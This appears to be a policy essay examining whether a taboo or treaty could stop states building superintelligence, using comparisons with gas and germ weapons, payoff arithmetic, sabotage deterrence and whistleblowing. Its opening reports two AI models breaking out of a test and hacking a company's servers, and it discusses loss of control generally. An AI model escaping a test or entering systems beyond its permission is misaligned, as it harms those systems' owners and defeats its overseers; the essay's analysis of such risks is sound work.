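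AI has had no event comparable to the gas attack at Ypres or the bombing of Hiroshima. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Kaplan took the episode as proof that AI has no aims of its own, since the models were only trying to do well in the test. A commentary by Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website described it as what people had long feared, but said that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

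### How companies and governments behave

Tannenwald's burden of proof, meaning who has to justify their position, is a better test of a taboo than opinion polls. In 2026 the burden still fell mostly on people who wanted to stop developing superintelligence.

Fang reports that Anthropic's chief executive called that autumn for slower AI research, and that the heads of OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies agreed, while those of Nvidia and Meta did not. *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic and OpenAI both had new models out and Anthropic was selling shares to the public. The executives may have been sincere. Each could say that their company would slow down if the others did, but that is reciprocity, which requires some way of knowing what the others are doing.

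A ban has support from an unusually varied group of political figures. Miotti lists Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and the retired admiral Mike Mullen among the people who called for one in 2025, and counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have asked for binding limits. They have little to lose by taking this position, so their support is less informative than that of a company that gave up a profitable project would be.

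On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI. Its author, Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

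The essay also calls for red lines that nobody may cross and says AI must always stay under human control, but it does not call for anyone to stop developing AI. It describes AI as a strategic technology, supports giving industry room to experiment, rejects "black-or-white" thinking about rules and suggests that countries begin with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. It ends by comparing AI to a fast horse that people must learn to ride. The essay is evidence that some in the Party take loss of control seriously, which matters for the argument from fear, but it shows almost no sign of a taboo.

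Four days later Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave little detail. Meanwhile, jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". They would probably not say this publicly if self-improving AI were taboo.

### Retaliation when the prize is enormous

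A ban on gas easily met the condition for a self-enforcing agreement, but a ban on superintelligence probably would not. In the earlier example, a state lost future payoffs worth 18 if the agreement ended. Suppose superintelligence raises the payoff from cheating to 100, while complying still brings 3. Cheating then gains 97, more than five times what the cheater can lose, so the threat of ending the agreement would not deter it even if discovery were certain.

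A low chance of detection weakens deterrence even when a state would gain little by cheating. If a hidden project has a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.18, so the threat deters only a state that expects to gain less than that. Even if governments were more patient and discounted the future by only 1 per cent a period instead of 10, the loss would rise to 198, and a 1 per cent chance of suffering it would still deter only a state that expected to gain less than 2.

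A state with a working superintelligence might also be too powerful for others to punish, and if it lost control of the system, there might be nobody left to punish it. Most violations would arguably be small steps towards superintelligence, and a rival could respond to each by resuming its own work. But the rival would have to detect those steps, and small experiments are the hardest to detect.

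### Threats of sabotage

Some strategists therefore propose stopping a dangerous project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would warn one another that they would sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. The warning alone might keep everyone cautious. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a series of possible escalating attacks, from hacking and corrupting a model's training to destroying data centres. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes before. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's, and the Allies sabotaged Germany's in the Second World War.

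Sabotage has a great advantage over punishment because it takes the prize away. With the same figures, a state gains 97 if its project succeeds and loses 18 if rivals wreck it. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once rivals can wreck about 84 per cent of projects in time. That rate is very high but possible, whereas no rate of punishment would have been enough.

To stop a rival's project, a state would have to find it, recognise what it was and act before it finished. Barnett and Scher stress that detection and response have to take less time than a country needs to break out. A training run on thousands of chips is fairly easy to find and disrupt, but if a little extra training of an existing model were enough to produce superintelligence, rivals might get no warning. Each attack would also teach the victim to defend itself better, so attackers might run out of methods that work.

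Security is also a problem, because a laboratory must be safe enough that terrorists cannot steal its models, yet open enough that a foreign power can watch and damage its work. Barnett and Scher suggest agreements that would keep projects exposed, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines, but these begin to look like arms control with inspection.

A threat of sabotage must also be believable. Bombing a data centre in peacetime would be an extreme step between nuclear powers, so a government that doubted its rival would attack might continue its project. An attack prompted by a false alarm could start a war. Such threats may still be worth having as a last resort, since they can work between governments that share no moral views. But they rely on espionage instead of agreed inspection, and do nothing to stop projects that spies cannot detect.

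### What would make superintelligence unwanted

Crootof's explanation of the laser ban and Devereaux's of the gas ban both suggest that states would easily give up superintelligence if they thought it was of little use. Hardly anybody thinks that of a superintelligence that would obey its owner. For states to give it up easily, their leaders would have to believe that it would not obey, or that weaker AI could already give them nearly everything they wanted.

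The belief that a superintelligence would not obey has a partial precedent in germ weapons, which Nixon's advisers thought risky and of limited use. Kaplan, by contrast, expects a superintelligence to merely sit and wait for instructions. If so, it would be the most useful tool ever made, and states would make an immense sacrifice by accepting a ban.

Such beliefs can also change. Soviet officers were losing interest in germ weapons until genetic engineering made them look promising again. Similarly, a method that seemed to make superintelligence safe would remove the main reason for restraint, even if the method didn't work. A government could persuade itself that its scientists had found such a method and keep it secret.

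### Four prohibitions compared

| Technology | Would others see a violation? | Value to the violator | How clear is the line? | People needed | Chance to punish afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in battle | Usually at once | A local advantage | Clear for lethal gas, blurred for tear gas | An army and its factories | Good, if the victim has gas or strong friends |
| Secret germ weapons | Perhaps not for years | Doubtful for most states | Blurred, since defensive research looks similar | Dozens of sites in the Soviet case; far fewer for a small stock | Possible, though the Soviet Union escaped it |
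| Gene-edited babies | Only if somebody talks | Fame now, perhaps profit later | Clear | A small team, a clinic and willing parents | Good; a court can jail a scientist |
| Superintelligence | Probably for large training runs; hardly at all for small experiments | Possibly decisive | Blurred until late | Thousands of experts now, perhaps few later | Perhaps none after a success |

Biological weapons are the closest precedent, but they offered a state that cheated far less than superintelligence would. The norm against chemical weapons survived Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and later use by Iraq and Syria because each breach did limited harm and left other states able to respond. If campaigners for a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, a norm against it could not survive a single successful breach.

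### Work a taboo could do alongside inspectors

A norm too weak to restrain states on its own might still make an agreement with inspections work better, for example by encouraging people to report secret projects. Suppose 200 people know about such a project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Stigma would raise that chance by making more of them feel complicit.

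In practice, people in secret programmes do not decide independently. Their employers select them for loyalty and tell them that the enemy is cheating too. Disapproval alone is not enough to make people report a project, as the silence of He Jiankui's confidants showed. They also need somewhere to report it and some protection if they do. About 70 per cent of American voters in both main parties support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the AI Policy Institute. Protection would be most valuable soon, because AI is replacing some of the people who might speak up. If only 20 people knew about a project, the chance of a report would fall to 18 per cent.

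Stigma could also slow the open research that gradually makes hardware limits obsolete. Journals could refuse papers on certain methods, and investors could refuse to fund that work. This would not stop a determined state, but a secret programme would have fewer outside ideas to borrow. However, research that moved into secret would be harder to monitor, and governments would have less warning of what is possible.

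A taboo may be most useful for getting inspectors admitted, as the stigma against gas helped to do in Syria after the Ghouta attack, and for making governments act on the inspectors' findings. Miotti emphasizes shared interest but still wants a treaty with checks, and argues that the concentrated supply of chips makes one feasible for now. That may stop being true within years as chips and methods improve, whereas it took 68 years to get from the Geneva Protocol to a gas ban with inspectors.

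### Evidence that would change minds

Dasdan would accept a verifiable pause of at least twelve months that included the major developers as proof that the pessimistic theory was wrong. Such a pause would be striking, but it would be only partial evidence for a taboo because it would be verified. Better evidence would be a company abandoning a promising line of research at heavy cost while its competitors carried on, or leading laboratories losing many of their best recruits, or their lenders, because of what they were trying to build.

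Private records would be better evidence about the argument from fear than speeches. The case for a self-enforcing ban would be much stronger if the records showed American and Chinese leaders telling their own advisers that they would not build a superintelligence even if they could be first, and much weaker if they showed that the leaders feared only the other side's superintelligence.

Pollsters could test for a taboo by asking what people would give up for a ban. The survey experiments on nuclear weapons varied the number of soldiers a strike would save, and a similar survey could vary the benefit of superintelligence, such as a cure for cancer or a lead over China. If support for a ban barely changed as the benefit grew, that would suggest a taboo. An AI disaster that killed many people without affecting investment or recruitment would do more to support the sceptics' view, as would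 a defector who revealed a secret project in a country that had promised not to have one.

Threats of sabotage would look like a better restraint if a state detected a dangerous project early and disabled it without starting a wider conflict, and a much worse one if a small team with a few dozen chips made an ordinary model dangerous before any intelligence service noticed.
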